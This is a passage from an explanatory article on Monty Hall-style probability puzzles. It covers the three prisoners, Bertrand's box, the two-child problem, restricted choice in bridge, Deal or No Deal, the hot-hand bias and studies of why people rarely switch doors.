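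A learns nothing about his own chances from the answer, because the warden was equally likely to give it whether or not A had the pardon. If A has it, the warden names B half the time. If A doesn't, B and C are equally likely to have it, and the warden names B only if C has it, which is again half the time. But the answer improves C's chances. The warden was certain to name B if C had the pardon, and would otherwise have named B only a quarter of the time (half the time if A had it, never if B did). The answer is therefore four times as likely if C has the pardon as if he doesn't, which changes his odds from 2 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour.

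Gardner argues that A's chance of a pardon stays 1/3 because the warden can always name someone other than A who will die. Shimojo and Ichikawa (1989), in *Intuitive reasoning about probability*, show that this reason is not enough. They give A and B a 1/4 chance of the pardon each and C a 1/2 chance. The warden can still always name someone other than A, but when he names B, A's chance falls to (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5. Falk (1990), in *Another Look at the Probabilities of the Notorious Three Prisoners*, examined several such intuitive rules for predicting how the prisoner's chance will change and found that none always works.

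With equal priors, A's chance also depends on what he asked.

- **A asks, "Will B die?" and the warden says yes.** The warden would say this for certain if the pardon was A's or C's, so each has a 1/2 chance.
- **C asks A's question instead, and the warden names B.** C is now the one whom the warden could not name, so C's chance is 1/3 and A's is 2/3.
- **A asks his original question, but the warden names B whenever he truthfully can.** This warden is the equivalent of Lazy Monty, and A's chance is 1/2.

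B dies in all three cases. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, explain A's mistake using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between "B will die" and "the guard reports that B will die". A used the first proposition when he should have used the second. If A has the pardon, the first is certain, but the second has a probability of only 1/2.

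The warden would toss the coin only if A had the pardon, so he objected that A might see the toss and work out the answer. A told him to wait until the next morning.

### Bertrand's box

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published an older puzzle of this kind in 1889. Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* gives his text in English. Three boxes look alike, and each has two drawers with one coin in each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each metal. You choose a box at random, open one of its drawers at random and find a gold coin. What is the chance that the other coin in the box is gold?

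The other coin is gold with probability 2/3. The box with two gold coins was certain to show gold, while the mixed box would have done so only half the time, so the box with two gold coins is twice as likely to be the one chosen. Many people instead answer 1/2, because two boxes remain possible.

Now suppose you open nothing. An informant looks at both coins and tells you whether at least one is gold, and the answer is yes. The informant would say yes for either box that contains gold, so the chance that both coins are gold is 1/2. The table covers 300 boxes, 100 of each kind.

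| Box | Random drawer shows gold | Informant says there is at least one gold coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two gold coins | 100 | 100 |
| One of each | 50 | 100 |
| Two silver coins | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 200 |
| Chance that both coins are gold | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The formula for a biased host covers both cases. If q is the chance that you would see or hear of gold when the box is mixed, both coins are gold with probability 1/(1 + q). The value of q is 1/2 if you open a random drawer and 1 if you ask about gold. If an informant names one metal in the box and prefers to name silver, q is 0, so both coins must be gold if he says "gold".

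Bertrand rejected 1/2 because the same reasoning would apply whichever metal appeared, so opening a drawer would raise the mixed box's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever was inside. He thought this could not be right. Downey argues in *Bertrand's Boxes* that he was right for the wrong reason, because opening a drawer can change a box's probability. In Downey's example, each box has three drawers, and the mixed box holds two gold coins and one silver. Finding gold raises the mixed box's chance from 1/3 to 2/5.

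Downey's figure is correct, but it doesn't refute Bertrand. In the three-drawer version, finding silver would lower the mixed box's chance to 1/4, and the average over both results is still 1/3. Bertrand was objecting to the impossible claim that the chance would rise whatever the drawer contained.

A well-known version uses three cards, one blue on both sides, one green on both sides and one with a side of each colour. You draw a card and see a blue face. This rules out the all-green card, but Falk, in *Conditional Probabilities*, warns against reasoning from that conclusion. She writes that what matters is "not only what we know but also how do we know ...". Here we know it from seeing a randomly chosen side of a randomly chosen card, so the probability that the other side is also blue is 2/3.

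Falk also met the problem in real life. A woman was expecting twins, and the possible pairs (two boys, two girls, one of each) were known to be equally likely. A test on cells from a randomly chosen twin showed a boy, so the chance of two boys was 2/3.

### The two children

For two children born separately, one of each sex is twice as likely as two girls, because the girl can be the older or the younger. (The puzzle assumes that boys and girls are equally common and that one child's sex has no bearing on the other's.) Suppose your new neighbours have two children. In an example from Rosenthal, you catch a glimpse of one child through the window and see a girl. Alternatively, you could ask the parents, "Is there at least one girl?" and hear them say yes. In 400 such families, the two kinds of evidence would turn up this often:

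| Older child, younger child | Parents answer yes | Glimpsed child is a girl |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, girl | 100 | 100 |
| Girl, boy | 100 | 50 |
| Boy, girl | 100 | 50 |
| Boy, boy | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 200 |
| Chance of two girls | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A family with one girl and one boy always answers yes when asked whether it has a girl, but if you glimpse one of the two children at random, you will see the boy half the time. Glimpsing a girl is therefore stronger evidence of two girls than a yes is, although both establish that there is at least one.

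Gardner had set the puzzle in May 1959, about boys. Mr Smith has two children, at least one of whom is a boy, and readers had to find the probability that both are boys, which Gardner gave as 1/3. In the October column that introduced the three prisoners, he accepted that readers had "correctly pointed out" that the answer depends on how the information was obtained. If somebody picks a family at random from all those with two children and at least one boy, the answer is 1/3. If an informant instead picks a family at random from all those with two children, chooses one of the children at random, and says "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl" according to that child's sex, the answer is 1/2. Gardner added that the puzzle had appeared "in unanswerable form" in one of the best recent college textbooks.

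Scientific American's *Melt Your Mind with These Probabilities*, which reprints a version of the May puzzle, still contains a mistake of this kind. Someone tosses two coins and tells you that at least one is heads, "picking this coin at random". The article recommends betting that the other is tails and gives your chance of winning as two in three. If the person picks a coin at random and reports what it shows, you will win only half the time.

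Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, argued that a model of such a problem must represent the procedure that produced the information as well as the information. In one case from this literature, you meet Mr Smith, a father of two, walking with a boy he introduces as his son. Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023), in *Variations on the two-child problem*, put the chance that the other child is a boy at 1/2 if Mr Smith chose at random which child to take, and 1/3 if he would never take a girl on a walk. They also describe a school meeting at which the principal asks families with boys to go to another room. If Mr Smith gets up, the chance that both his children are boys is 1/3, because the principal has in effect asked him whether he has a boy.

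In 1986, a critic named Nathan objected that Bar-Hillel and Falk were applying mathematics to questions too ambiguous to have an answer, and argued that such puzzles should first be made uniquely soluble. Bar-Hillel replied in *How To Solve Probability Teasers* that real-life problems seldom come in that form. Both positions are compatible with Gardner's correction. The puzzle as printed has no single answer, but someone who hears such a remark still has to decide how to interpret it.

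Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, shows that the chance of two boys can be as low as 0 or as high as 1, depending on how the father chooses what to say. A father who boasts of as many sons as he can would say "I have two boys" if he had two, so if he says "at least one", the chance is 0. A father who plays down his sons would mention a daughter if he had one, so the chance is 1. Now suppose that a father of two boys always makes the remark about boys, and a father of one boy and one girl makes it with probability q. The chance of two boys is then 1/(1 + 2q). A listener with no reason to expect one sex to be mentioned over the other should set q to 1/2, which gives a chance of 1/2. The answer is 1/3 only if q is 1, which means that a father of one boy and one girl always mentions the boy.

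In 2010, Gary Foshee told a gathering of puzzle enthusiasts that he had two children, one of them "a boy born on a Tuesday", and asked for the chance that he had two boys. Many mathematicians answered 13/27. Khovanova works out when that answer is right, using the 196 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday for two children. The table shows how many times, on average, each procedure would produce a report of a boy born on a Tuesday.

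| Procedure | Fathers of one boy | Fathers of two boys | Chance of two boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| You ask, "Do you have a son born on a Tuesday?" | 14 | 13 | 13/27 |
| A father with at least one son gives the weekday of a son chosen at random | 14 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Any father gives the sex and weekday of a child chosen at random | 7 | 7 | 1/2 |

The day matters in the first procedure because a father of two boys has nearly twice the chance of a yes that a father of one boy has. Although every boy is born on some day, an answer of 13/27 for each day doesn't imply 13/27 for all fathers who have a boy, because the groups for different days overlap. A man with a son born on a Tuesday and another born on a Wednesday belongs to both days' groups, so averaging over the days counts him twice. Börgers and Nour Eddine use the same overlap argument to answer a similar objection about a boy's name.

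### Restricted choice in bridge

Bridge players have a rule for this kind of evidence, the *principle of restricted choice*. A player who holds two equivalent cards could play either, so seeing one of them played is evidence that the player doesn't hold the other.

In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards. In every round each player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if possible, and the highest card of that suit normally wins. One player, the declarer, also plays their partner's cards, which lie face up on the table. The declarer can see 26 cards and has to work out how the other 26 are divided between the two opponents, the defenders.

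In a deal from Pavlicek (1989), in *Look at the Forest, Not Just a Tree*, the declarer's side has nine spades, including the ace, king and ten. The defenders, West and East, have the queen, jack, 8 and 7. The declarer plays the ace, and West plays the jack while East plays a low card. Suppose the declarer leads a second spade and East plays the other low card. Only the queen is missing, and the declarer, who plays next, must choose between two cards:

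- **The king** is right if West began with the queen and jack, because West must now play the queen and lose it.
- **The ten** is right if West began with the jack alone. East then has the queen but has already played a lower card, so the ten wins.

The deal itself slightly favours playing the king. West is dealt exactly the queen and jack of these four cards in 6.78% of deals, and the jack alone in 6.22%. The ratio is 12 to 11 because, if West has the jack and East has the 8 and 7, West's hand has 12 places left for the queen and East's has 11.

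The jack that West played reverses this advantage. West had to play the jack if it was alone, but could have played either card from the queen and jack, because they are adjacent in rank and neither could beat the ace. If West chooses at random between them, the probability of seeing the jack is 1 when it is alone and 1/2 when West holds both. The odds in favour of the ten are therefore 11 × 1 to 12 × 1/2, or 11 to 6, so the ten wins with probability 11/17, or 64.7%.

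La Jolla Bridge gives the same figure and notes that many bridge books round the odds to 2 to 1. They would be exactly 2 to 1, as in the Monty Hall problem, if the two holdings were equally likely to begin with. Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, identify the principle with the updating factor in the odds form of Bayes' rule, which here is the 2 that multiplies 11 to 12. (In Pavlicek's deal West did have both cards, so the ten would have lost.)

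The advice changes if West always plays the lower of two equivalent cards. For example, in 34 deals West might have both cards 12 times, the jack alone 11 times and the queen alone 11 times.

| West's habit with both cards | West plays the jack | Ten wins | West plays the queen | Ten wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 17 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Always plays the jack | 23 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

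If a lazy West always plays the jack from queen and jack, the king is the better choice when the jack appears, winning 12 times in 23. When the queen appears, the ten is certain to win. A declarer who knows the habit and chooses accordingly wins 23 of the 34 deals, against 22 for one who always plays the ten. Unlike a game-show contestant with equal priors, the declarer gains from knowing the habit, because West is slightly more likely to be dealt both cards than the jack alone. When the jack appears, the king is the better play if West chooses the jack from queen and jack more than 11 times in 12.

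Restricted choice doesn't apply if the defender would have played the same card from either holding. In an example from *Bridge Paradoxes*, the only alternative would have been a "moronic" play of the jack, so the likelihoods are equal and the original odds of 6.8 to 6.2 stand.

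## Does the same reasoning hold when cases, cards or players are eliminated one by one?

The same reasoning holds, and the answer depends on whether the eliminations could have removed the prize. If someone removes cases or cards blindly and the prize happens to survive, the last two are equally likely to hold it. If someone removes them while avoiding the prize, the player's own case or card is less likely to hold it than the other one left. In a sporting contest, survival is also evidence of strength, because a strong fighter is more likely to win.

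### Deal or No Deal

In the television game *Deal or No Deal*, 26 closed cases hold different sums of money. The player takes one case and then opens the others one by one, without knowing what any of them contains. Suppose only the player's case and one other remain closed, and the top prize of $1,000,000 has not appeared. The two cases are equally likely to hold it, so swapping gives no advantage, unlike in the standard Monty Hall problem, where the host knows where the prize is and avoids revealing it.

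The same reasoning applies to the earlier card game, in which you hope to have drawn the ace of spades and a dealer turns over 50 of the other 51 cards. The table compares blind removal with removal by someone who avoids the prize, across 26 case games and 52 card deals.

| Game | Prize in your case or card | Prize in the other one left | Prize revealed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, opened blindly | 1 | 1 | 24 |
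| Cases, removed by an informed host | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Cards, turned over blindly | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Cards, turned over by a dealer who looks | 1 | 51 | 0 |

With blind removal, the top prize is still in play at the end in only 2 of 26 games on average, and swapping wins in one of those two. With an informed host, the prize is always still in play, and the other remaining case holds it with probability 25/26. A spectator could soon tell the two card dealers apart, because a blind dealer gets down to the last two cards without revealing the ace in only one deal out of 26 on average. A dealer who does it twice in a row is almost certainly looking at the cards.

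A listener named Mark wrote to the Math Factor, a University of Arkansas podcast, about a game in which only the $1,000,000 and $10 cases remained. He had heard that he should always swap, but he couldn't see why, since each case had begun with the same chance of holding the top prize and those chances had risen together as other cases were opened. The podcast's reply, *Deal or No Deal* (2008), agrees with him about the television game. It adds that the answer depends on "WHO is doing the eliminating and with what knowledge", or more exactly, on whether the top prize was at risk at every stage.

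Efficient Librarian's *Deal or No Deal, Mr Hall!* makes the mistake that Mark avoided. A contestant called Luis reaches the last two cases with $750,000 still in play and thinks his case has a 50:50 chance of holding it. The article argues that the chance is still 1 in 26, because the sums don't move between cases. But the same argument would give his case a 1 in 26 chance of holding the smaller sum. His case must hold one or the other, so the two chances must add up to 1, but these add up to 1/13. Luis probably picked a low sum at the start, but the other case was just as likely to contain one.

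If a game mixes blind and informed removals, their order matters. Suppose the player blindly opens 20 cases without finding the top prize, and an informed host then removes four more that don't contain it. When the host takes over, each of the six remaining cases has a 1/6 chance of holding the prize. His removals don't change the chance for the player's case, so the other remaining case has a 5/6 chance.

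Now suppose the host removes his four cases first. The player's case stays at 1/26, or 21/546, and the other 21 cases share the remaining 25/26, which gives each of them 25/546. If the player then opens 20 cases blindly and misses the top prize, the odds between the last two stay at 25 to 21 in favour of the other case, which gives it a chance of 25/46, or about 0.54. The host's four informed removals are weaker evidence for the other case here than when he removes four cases from five, because they leave 21 survivors instead of one.

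### A contest between three fighters

The economist Joshua Miller turned the Monty Hall problem into a boxing contest. One of three boxers always beats the other two, who are evenly matched. You guess blindly that A is the strong one. The other two then fight, and B beats C. Should you stay with A or switch to B?

| Strong fighter | Prior | Chance that B beats C | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
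|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihoods of 1/2, 1 and 0 are the same as those of the standard host opening door 3 after the contestant picks door 1. Miller explained the connection by imagining a fight between the two unpicked doors, after which the host opens the losing door. A car always beats a goat, but two goats are evenly matched.

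*Josh Miller’s alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, records his discussion with Miller. Gelman suspected that people choose B for the wrong reason. He thought they hear that B beat C, conclude that B is the better fighter, and so would put B's chance of beating A close to 1, when it is 2/3. He suggested a tennis professional and two amateurs instead, because a win at tennis sounds less decisive than a knockout. Miller agreed that his version makes the right choice clearer, but not necessarily the probability.

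A commenter objected that the contest resembles the game show only if B and C fight *because* you picked A. Miller replied that the organisers could choose the pair independently of your guess. Miller was right, provided you know who fought. If each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to fight first, the chance that B and C fight first is 1/3 whoever the strong fighter is, so this factor cancels when you compare each fighter's chance of being the strong one.

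The commenter had a better point about a spectator stuck in the car park, who sees C leave after losing the first bout but doesn't know whom C fought. If A is the strong fighter, C loses to A in one of the three possible pairings and to B half the time in another, so the total chance of seeing C leave is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The chance is the same if B is the strong fighter. A and B are therefore equally likely to be the strong fighter, and the spectator has no reason to change their guess.

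The schedule also matters if the organisers know who the strong fighter is. If they always save that fighter for the second bout, A must be the strong one, even though B has just won.

### More fighters and less certain winners

Suppose there are n fighters, one of whom always wins while the rest are evenly matched. You pick A, who sits out while the others fight knockout bouts until only B is left. If B is the strong fighter, B was certain to survive. If A is the strong fighter, the other n − 1 were evenly matched, so with a random draw B had a 1/(n − 1) chance of surviving. The odds that B is the strong fighter are therefore n − 1 to 1, a probability of (n − 1)/n. With 100 fighters this is 0.99, the same as with 100 doors when the standard host leaves one other door closed.

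If you know the order in which they fought, B's chance can be different. Suppose four of five fighters take part, and the winner of each bout stays on to face the next fighter. The last to enter needs only one win, but either of the first two needs three.

| B's place in the order | Bouts B had to win | Chance that B survives if A is the strong fighter | Chance that B is the strong fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
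| First or second | 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| Third | 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column uses the biased-host formula, 1/(1 + q), where q is now the chance that B would have survived if A were the strong fighter. Surviving is weaker evidence of strength for a fighter who fights last, just as staying closed is weaker evidence for a door that a biased host prefers to leave closed. Averaged over all possible survivors, the survivor is still the strong fighter with probability 4/5.

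So far the strong fighter has never lost. Now go back to three fighters and suppose that the strong one beats either of the others with probability s, which is at least 1/2. B beats C with probability 1/2 if A is the strong fighter, s if B is, and 1 − s if C is. These add up to 3/2, so dividing each by 3/2 gives the posteriors:

A: 1/3, B: 2s/3, C: 2(1 − s)/3

A's chance of being the strong fighter stays at 1/3 whatever s is. If A is not the strong fighter, B and C are equally likely to be, so B wins with probability (s + (1 − s))/2 = 1/2. If A is the strong fighter, B's chance of winning is also 1/2, so the result is no evidence about A. B is a better choice than A whenever s is above 1/2, but is more likely than not to be the strong fighter only if s is above 3/4.

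A bet on the next bout is different, because the weaker fighter might win it. If A then fights B, A wins with probability s if A is the strong fighter, 1 − s if B is, and 1/2 if C is. Weighting these probabilities by the posteriors gives A an overall chance of (1 + 2s − 2s²)/3.

| s | A is the strong fighter | B is | C is | A beats B in the next bout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
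| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |

Unless s is 1, C could still be the strong fighter after losing. If you then learn for certain that C is not, only A and B remain, with odds of 2s to 1 in favour of B, so B's chance is 2s/(1 + 2s). Switching wins with this same probability when a forgetful host reveals a goat, if he tries to avoid the car but succeeds only with probability s after a wrong first pick. The probability is 2/3 when s is 1, as with the standard host, 1/2 when s is 1/2, as with the random host, and 3/5 when s is 3/4.

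### Looking for lost keys

A search that finds nothing can change the probabilities in the same way as opening cases blindly without revealing the prize. In the lost-keys example from Fallis and Lewis, finding your pockets empty makes it more likely that the keys are in your backpack, but also more likely that they are in the car, which you were too tired to search. If the three places were equally likely at first, the backpack and the car now each have a 1/2 chance.

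Now suppose a friend who knows where the keys are agrees to name one place where they are not, but never the car. If the keys are in the car, the friend tosses a coin to choose between your pockets and your backpack. The friend says, "Not in your pockets." The friend is following the standard host's rule, so the probability that the keys are in the car stays at 1/3, and the probability that they are in the backpack rises to 2/3. Either way, you learn that your pockets are empty, but the keys are more likely to be in the car if you found this out by searching.

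If patting your pockets fails to find the keys one time in four when they are there, the likelihood of finding nothing is 1/4 if the keys are in your pockets and 1 if they are in the backpack or the car. The posteriors are 1/9 for your pockets and 4/9 each for the backpack and the car. The places you haven't searched still become more likely, but by less than if the search had been reliable.

As a search continues without success, the next place can become more likely to hold the missing item while the search as a whole becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 2/10 chance that you left your keys at a friend's house, and a 1/10 chance for each of eight drawers at home. If you find no keys in the first seven drawers, the odds between the last drawer and the friend's house are still 1 to 2. The chance that the keys are in the last drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/3, and the chance that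 they are at the friend's house has risen from 2/10 to 2/3. But the chance that they are at home has fallen from 8/10 to 1/3.

### Heads after heads

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found a similar effect in coin flips. A researcher flips a fair coin a fixed number of times and, whenever it lands heads, records the result of the next flip. The expected share of heads among the recorded flips is less than 1/2.

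| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | none |
| TTH | none | none |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have a flip to record. Their shares add up to 5/2, so the average is 5/12.

A fair coin still lands heads half the time after a head, and four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads. The average is lower because each sequence counts equally, however many flips Jack records in it. HHT and HHH have two recorded flips each, and three of those four are heads, but each of those four flips counts half as much as a recorded flip in the other sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo note that if Jack combined many sequences and weighted each by its number of recorded flips, the bias would shrink towards zero.

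This connects to the Monty Hall problem if Jack chooses one of his recorded flips at random and asks you to guess it. The chance that it is heads equals the expected share of heads among those flips, 5/12. Cut the Knot's *A Search for heads and Its Consequences* derives this figure from the position of the chosen flip.

- **Jack chooses the second flip.** The first flip must have been heads. If the second was tails, it is the only flip he could have chosen, because the third doesn't follow a head. If the second was heads, he could have chosen the second or the third. The likelihoods are 1 for tails and 1/2 for heads, so the second flip is heads with probability 1/3.
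- **Jack chooses the third flip.** Whether it is heads or tails makes no difference to which flips he could have chosen, because no flip comes after it. It is heads with probability 1/2.

He is equally likely to choose either position, so the overall chance of heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

When Jack chooses the second flip, the likelihoods are the same as for the standard host. A head gives Jack two flips to choose from, just as a match gives the host two doors, while a tail leaves him no choice. As in bridge, the restricted choice is the more likely explanation. In *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, Miller and Sanjurjo compare researchers who overlook this kind of selection with contestants who don't see what they can learn from the host's choice.

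The answer depends on Jack's rule for choosing a flip, just as it depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If Jack always chooses the earliest flip he can, that flip is heads with probability 1/2, because he now chooses the second flip whenever the first is heads. If he always chooses the latest, the probability falls to 1/3.

Miller and Sanjurjo use the effect to design a lottery that looks fair but isn't. A ticket costs $5, and someone flips a coin four times and records each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there are no flips to record, the coin is flipped four more times and the earlier flips are ignored. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six require a new round. The ticket therefore wins four times in ten on average and is worth $4.

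### The hot hand in basketball

The coin-flip result matters for a long dispute about whether basketball players have a "hot hand", a spell in which they are more likely to score. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University took up to 100 shots each, from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after at least three hits in a row and 45% after at least three misses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

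The comparison assumed that a player with a constant chance of scoring would do equally well after hits and after misses. But choosing shots that follow a streak creates the same bias as choosing flips that follow a head. It lowers the expected share of hits after a run of hits and raises it after a run of misses. For a player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of scoring, Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that the expected difference between the two shares is minus 8 percentage points. The observed difference of plus 4 is therefore 12 points higher than expected without a hot hand.

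When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures for each player's own scoring rate, the average difference was 13 points and statistically significant. The corrected difference favoured shots after hits for 19 of the 25 players with enough data, up from 15 before the correction. They reached the same conclusion with a test that avoids the bias by comparing each player's results with rearrangements of the same hits and misses. In a later study of Olympic players by other researchers, with only 40 shots each, the bias was larger, and correcting it changed the difference from about minus 2 points to plus 18.

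Gelman wrote in *hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015) that Miller had come to his office and convinced him of the argument. It has been hard to explain to a wider public. Rinott and Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Comments on a Hot Hand Paper by Miller and Sanjurjo (2015)*, set out to restate the main point more simply for non-mathematicians, and *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015) criticizes a New York Times article about the research for "numerical nonsense".

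The corrected results support the belief that hot hands exist, but not every judgement that players and coaches make about them. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that people may sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, or overestimate the effect of a real one.

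## Do people and language models notice when the host's rule changes?

Most people don't notice when the host's rule changes. They keep their first pick and call the two closed doors equally likely, whether the host has to show a goat, opens a door at random or follows a rule that nobody has explained to them. In the usual baseline study, Granberg and Brown (1995) found that only 13% of 228 people chose to switch. Granberg (1999) found in *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma* that students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States all tended to stick, both when that was the right choice and when they should have switched.

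One explanation is that people divide the chances equally among the remaining doors, regardless of what the host did. Another is that they reasonably distrust him, since he might be offering the switch only because they have found the car, as Hall did to Tierney. Changing the host's rule helps to distinguish these explanations, because people who divide the chances equally will give the same answer under every rule, while distrustful people should stop suspecting the host once the rule leaves him no choice.

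### Three hosts and the same answer

Mueser and Granberg gave questionnaires to 328 students, each of whom answered up to four versions of the puzzle without being told how they had done. In every version a "thoroughly honest" host had hidden a car, the student pointed to door 1, and the host showed a goat behind door 3. Each student met only one of three rules:

- The host announced beforehand that he would open another door to reveal a goat and then let the student choose again. This is in effect the standard host.
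- The host announced nothing beforehand, as in *Parade*.
- The host announced that he would open one of the three doors at random, which could have been the student's own. Once he has shown a goat behind door 3, the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car.

The table covers the students whose first puzzle did not mention what the host wanted.

| Host's rule | Students | Chose to switch | Best choice |
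|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat behind another door | 54 | 19% | Switch |
| Unstated | 53 | 11% | Depends on the rule |
| Opens any door at random | 56 | 18% | Either |

The differences are not statistically significant. A small effect could go undetected in groups of this size, but if the students had understood the first rule, nearly all of that group would have switched. About 80% of the students said that sticking and switching each had a 1/2 chance of winning. That is correct for the random host, but the students who faced him understood no more than the others. Most students in all three groups explained that the prize was behind one of two doors, so the odds were even.

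### Equal chances or distrust?

Mueser and Granberg see some sense in the students' answers. A contestant does best by always refusing to switch if the host wants to keep the car and can choose when to offer a switch, and people meet knowledgeable opponents more often than hosts bound by a rule. To test this idea, Mueser and Granberg added to later puzzles in the questionnaire that the host wanted the student to lose, or to win. The table shows the share who switched in each case.

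| Host's rule | Host wants the student to lose | Host wants the student to win |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat behind another door | 32% | 28% |
| Unstated | 11% | 30% |
| Opens any door at random | 27% | 29% |

The host's motive made a difference only when the rule was unstated, which is the only case in which it should. Mueser and Granberg suggest that about 70% of students stick whatever they read, 10% always switch, and the remaining 20% avoid switching only when a hostile host would be free to trick them. (These students answered a hostile and a friendly version one after the other, which may have drawn their attention to the motive.)

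Students gave more weight to the host's motive when he offered them $100 to switch. He made the offer after their first pick, and none of the rules mentioned it, so even a host who always showed a goat could have meant it as a lure or a hint. When the host always showed a goat, 56% of students switched if he wanted them to lose and 78% if he wanted them to win. Some wrote that a hostile host would pay them to switch only if switching would lose.

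People can therefore have good reasons to be suspicious, but suspicion doesn't explain the main result. When the host had promised to show a goat and allow a second choice, he couldn't use the offer against anyone, yet 81% still stuck with their first door. If the rule was unstated, a distrustful contestant could arrive at even odds by imagining a host who always offers a switch when the first pick is the car and otherwise tosses a coin to decide. But that can't be why people say 1/2 when the rule excludes such a host.

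Wilcox provides stronger evidence by checking whether people knew the likelihoods. The 50 participants were Americans who had never heard of the problem and had passed questions about what the host may do. Wilcox first asked them how likely the host was to open door C if the car was behind door A, their first pick, and then if it was behind door B. 42 participants correctly answered 50% and 100%, but 40 of those 42 still judged the two closed doors equally likely. None of the 50 gave the correct 1/3 and 2/3, and only four chose to switch, although Wilcox had promised a bonus for correct answers.

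Those 40 people understood that the host was twice as likely to open door C if the car was behind door B. They accepted his rule, so they weren't imagining a host who might withhold the offer. But they didn't treat his choice of door as evidence. Wilcox calls this error *likelihood neglect*.

Wilcox also tested a version with a biased host. If the first pick, door A, hides the car, this host opens the right-hand door, C, only 10% of the time. That makes q 1/10 in the formula for a biased host, so switching wins with probability 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11 when the host opens door C. Of 25 people who saw only this version, one chose the right answer from the list and 21 said 50%, which is also the usual answer to the standard problem.

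An experiment in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) supports the same conclusion. It varied the numbers of prizes and doors, and participants' estimates matched the number of prizes divided by the number of unopened doors. That calculation is the crossing-out shortcut, which people seem to use for every host, not just the random one.

### Why even odds lead people to stay

Believing that the odds are even can explain why people see no advantage in switching, but not why so few switch. If they were indifferent, about half should switch. Only about a fifth did so among Mueser and Granberg's students who said the chances were equal and whose host had to show a goat. Up to half of the students who explained a choice wrote something like "My first choice is usually right", which cannot be true of a blind pick among three doors.

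Some students compared the puzzle to changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam. In an exam, someone who learns that one option is wrong has usually learned it in a way that didn't depend on which option they had picked. Mueser and Granberg illustrate this with a traveller choosing between three roads, only one of which leads to Bath. A philosopher who knows the way writes each road's destination on a separate slip, and the traveller draws one slip at random. If it rules out road 3, the odds between roads 1 and 2 stay the same, so a traveller who favoured road 1 even slightly should keep to it.

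Regret is another reason people stay. According to *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, a review of the research, people feel worse about losing after a switch than after staying, and they overestimate how often they switched and lost. The review also describes an experiment in which participants first watched a virtual player in a rigged game. They switched less than half the time even after seeing switching produce 90% of the wins, but stuck every time after seeing a player stick and win 90% of the time.

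The $100 offer roughly shows how strong this preference is. Among students who thought the odds were even and faced the host who had to show a goat, about three quarters switched when he offered the money. The rest turned it down, although they thought switching would not reduce their chance of winning. But the money was hypothetical, and these groups had fewer than 20 students each.

### More boxes, but the same odds

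Adding doors makes the correct answer more persuasive when someone explains it, as vos Savant did with a million doors. Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev (2008), in *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, tested whether adding options also helps without an explanation. They asked 32 students to imagine a $20 prize in one of several boxes, with either 3 or 100 boxes in total. A "fair and unbiased" host who knew where the prize was said he would eliminate only boxes without the prize, then opened all but one of the boxes the student hadn't chosen. Of the 16 students with 3 boxes, 1 switched, compared with 8 of the 16 with 100 boxes.

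The extra boxes changed the students' choices but not their median estimate of the chance that the chosen box held the prize, which was 0.5 in both groups. Of the six people who switched with 100 boxes and gave an estimate, four said 0.5, when the correct figure was 0.99.

Stibel and colleagues suggest that people can't keep many boxes in mind at once, so they group together all the boxes they didn't pick. People give this group more weight than a single box and transfer some of that weight to the last box left in it, although they don't turn the feeling into a probability. In a second experiment, with 5 to 10 boxes, people switched more often as the number of boxes rose. Based on their theory, the researchers expected a jump at about the limit of short-term memory, which they put at roughly seven items, but they found only a marginal difference when they compared seven boxes directly with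 eight.

Their third experiment kept three boxes and overloaded memory in another way. People recruited online read the puzzle, and one group then had to remember seven shapes while answering. Of those without the shapes, 5 of 36 switched, compared with 23 of 46 of those with them. Stibel and colleagues count this as better decision-making, but about half the distracted group would also have switched if they had answered at random. Random answers would also explain why 8 of 16 people switched with 100 boxes. Losing an irrational attachment to the first box would be enough to produce either result.

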